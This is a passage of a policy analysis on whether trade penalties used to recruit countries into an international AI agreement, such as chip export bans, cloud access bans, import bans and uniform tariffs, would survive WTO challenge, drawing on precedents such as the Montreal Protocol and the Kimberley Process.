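The EU, China, Japan and dozens of other WTO members have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, but the United States has not joined them. China could therefore take a complaint about Dutch or Japanese limits on chipmaking machines to a final decision, while the United States could block a complaint about its own limits on chips. Allies that followed the United States in imposing limits would be more exposed to a ruling than the United States would.

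Even a ruling that members adopt comes slowly and doesn't compensate for past losses. Suppose an unlawful tariff costs a country $10 billion a year. If the panel takes two years and the losing side gets 15 months to comply, the country loses $32.5 billion before it may retaliate. After that it can withdraw trade benefits worth no more than $10 billion a year. A penalty that persuaded the country to join within three years would therefore succeed before the country could lawfully retaliate.

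Small countries gain even less from winning. Antigua challenged the American ban on foreign betting websites and won in 2005. The United States had unintentionally opened its market to betting services, and its public morals defence failed because American law seemed to allow some domestic online betting on horse races. Antigua asked to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, but arbitrators allowed only $21 million, and the United States kept its ban. Governments that listed computer services in their trade commitments in the 1990s may likewise have opened their markets to foreign AI services that nobody had imagined then.

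Larger countries can still apply pressure. Indonesia won its palm oil case against the EU because the EU had applied its rules unfairly, as the United States had done with shrimp. After the EU missed the 24 February 2026 deadline for correcting them, Indonesia asked to retaliate by $2.8 billion to $5.6 billion a year, according to World Trade Scanner. In June the two sides agreed on the order of the remaining steps (EEAS, *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026*, 2026). In July the European Parliament rejected the Commission's amended rules, so the EU still hasn't complied.

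A target that retaliates without WTO authorization also breaks the rules. In 2023 a WTO panel found that the tariffs China imposed in response to American metal tariffs were unlawful (USTR (2023)). But China's mineral controls did more to change American policy than any of its WTO cases. Without a working court, members of an AI agreement may therefore face worse retaliation than a judge would have allowed.

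### Why nobody challenged the ozone ban

The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members was open to the same complaints. During the negotiations, the drafters consulted a lawyer from the GATT secretariat, who thought Article XX would probably cover the ban. The ban's design also matched what the Appellate Body later required in US–Shrimp, since a non-member that met the controls could trade as if it had joined, and members were also giving up the same chemicals.

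Only a GATT member outside the Protocol would have had a reason to sue, and the countries with much trade at stake soon joined. Until 1995 a government that lost a GATT case could also block the ruling, so a complaint would have achieved little. As a result, no panel has ever confirmed that the ban was lawful.

An AI penalty would probably not be so lucky. China would have a great deal to lose and every reason to complain.

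### How four AI penalties would fare

The table runs from the measure that would be easiest to defend to the one that would be hardest.

| Measure | Rules it breaks | Best defence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on cloud or model access | perhaps none | security exception for services | unequal treatment of foreign-owned cloud companies |
| Chip export ban | equal treatment, quantitative restrictions | security exception | neutral countries that just won't join |
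| Import ban on AI-made goods | equal treatment, quantitative restrictions | protection of human life | little proof that the goods are dangerous |
| Uniform tariff | equal treatment, tariff ceilings | a special waiver | covers goods unrelated to AI |

An access ban carries the least legal risk because the services agreement has few rules on what a country refuses to sell. The main risk is in how members word the ban. If a member let American-owned cloud companies in its territory serve non-members but barred Chinese-owned ones there from doing so, China could complain that the member was treating Chinese companies worse.

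A ban on chip exports to non-members plainly breaks Article XI of the GATT, so it would be legal only if an exception applied, and that would depend on the target. Members of the AI agreement would have a good chance of defending a ban against a military rival under the security exception. To defend a ban against other countries, they would need Article XX, and would have to show that they limited their own AI and would supply chips to any country that met the same standard.

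The import ban would be much easier to defend if it covered only AI services and products with a model running inside them. Members could then argue that the product itself was unsafe, as they do with cars that have faulty brakes. A car that a foreign model helped design may be safe, and banning it would protect people only indirectly, by pressuring the government that failed to regulate the model.

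The uniform tariff has the weakest legal case. Mavroidis and Tarr defend theirs by arguing that discrimination needs only a reasonable relation to its purpose, but they concede that their club raises unsettled questions. Their argument works better for carbon than for AI, because a country's whole economy emits carbon. A tariff on a country's coffee would be much harder to justify by what its AI laboratories do. Yet in Nordhaus's model members can profit from a uniform tariff, whereas they lose sales from the bans that are easier to defend.

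### What the treaty's own text can settle

An AI treaty could include a clause in which its members accept the penalties and promise not to challenge them at the WTO. The WTO's Appellate Body suggested in 2015 that governments can give up their right to complain if they do so clearly. But a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, as Nordhaus notes, so non-members, the countries the penalties are meant to recruit, would keep all their WTO rights and could still complain.

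Protection against non-members has to come from the WTO or the United Nations. Nordhaus proposed "climate amendments" to trade law that would allow uniform tariffs on non-members and forbid them to retaliate. He thought that justifying his tariff under the existing exceptions would cast doubt on its legitimacy and on whether it would last. He also wanted the amendments to identify climate change as an especially grave threat, so that governments wouldn't use such tariffs "for every worthy initiative". Supporters of an AI club would be asking for a second exception of this kind.

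Amending Article I or II requires the consent of every WTO member, including the countries that would pay the tariff. Mavroidis and Tarr reject this route because the only two amendments the WTO has passed took about twenty years.

A waiver is quicker. In 2003 WTO members waived the rules for governments that refuse to trade rough diamonds with countries outside the Kimberley Process, a scheme to keep rebel armies from selling the stones. It is the clearest case of the WTO approving a trade ban on non-members. A waiver formally needs the support of three quarters of the members, but in practice they decide by consensus, so one determined opponent could block it. The diamond ban hurt no major power, but China would object to a waiver for a chip ban it hadn't accepted.

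The UN Security Council could also order the penalty, which would bring it under the UN Charter clause of Article XXI. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto such an order. If those five had already joined the agreement, they could make penalties on the remaining countries lawful without WTO approval.
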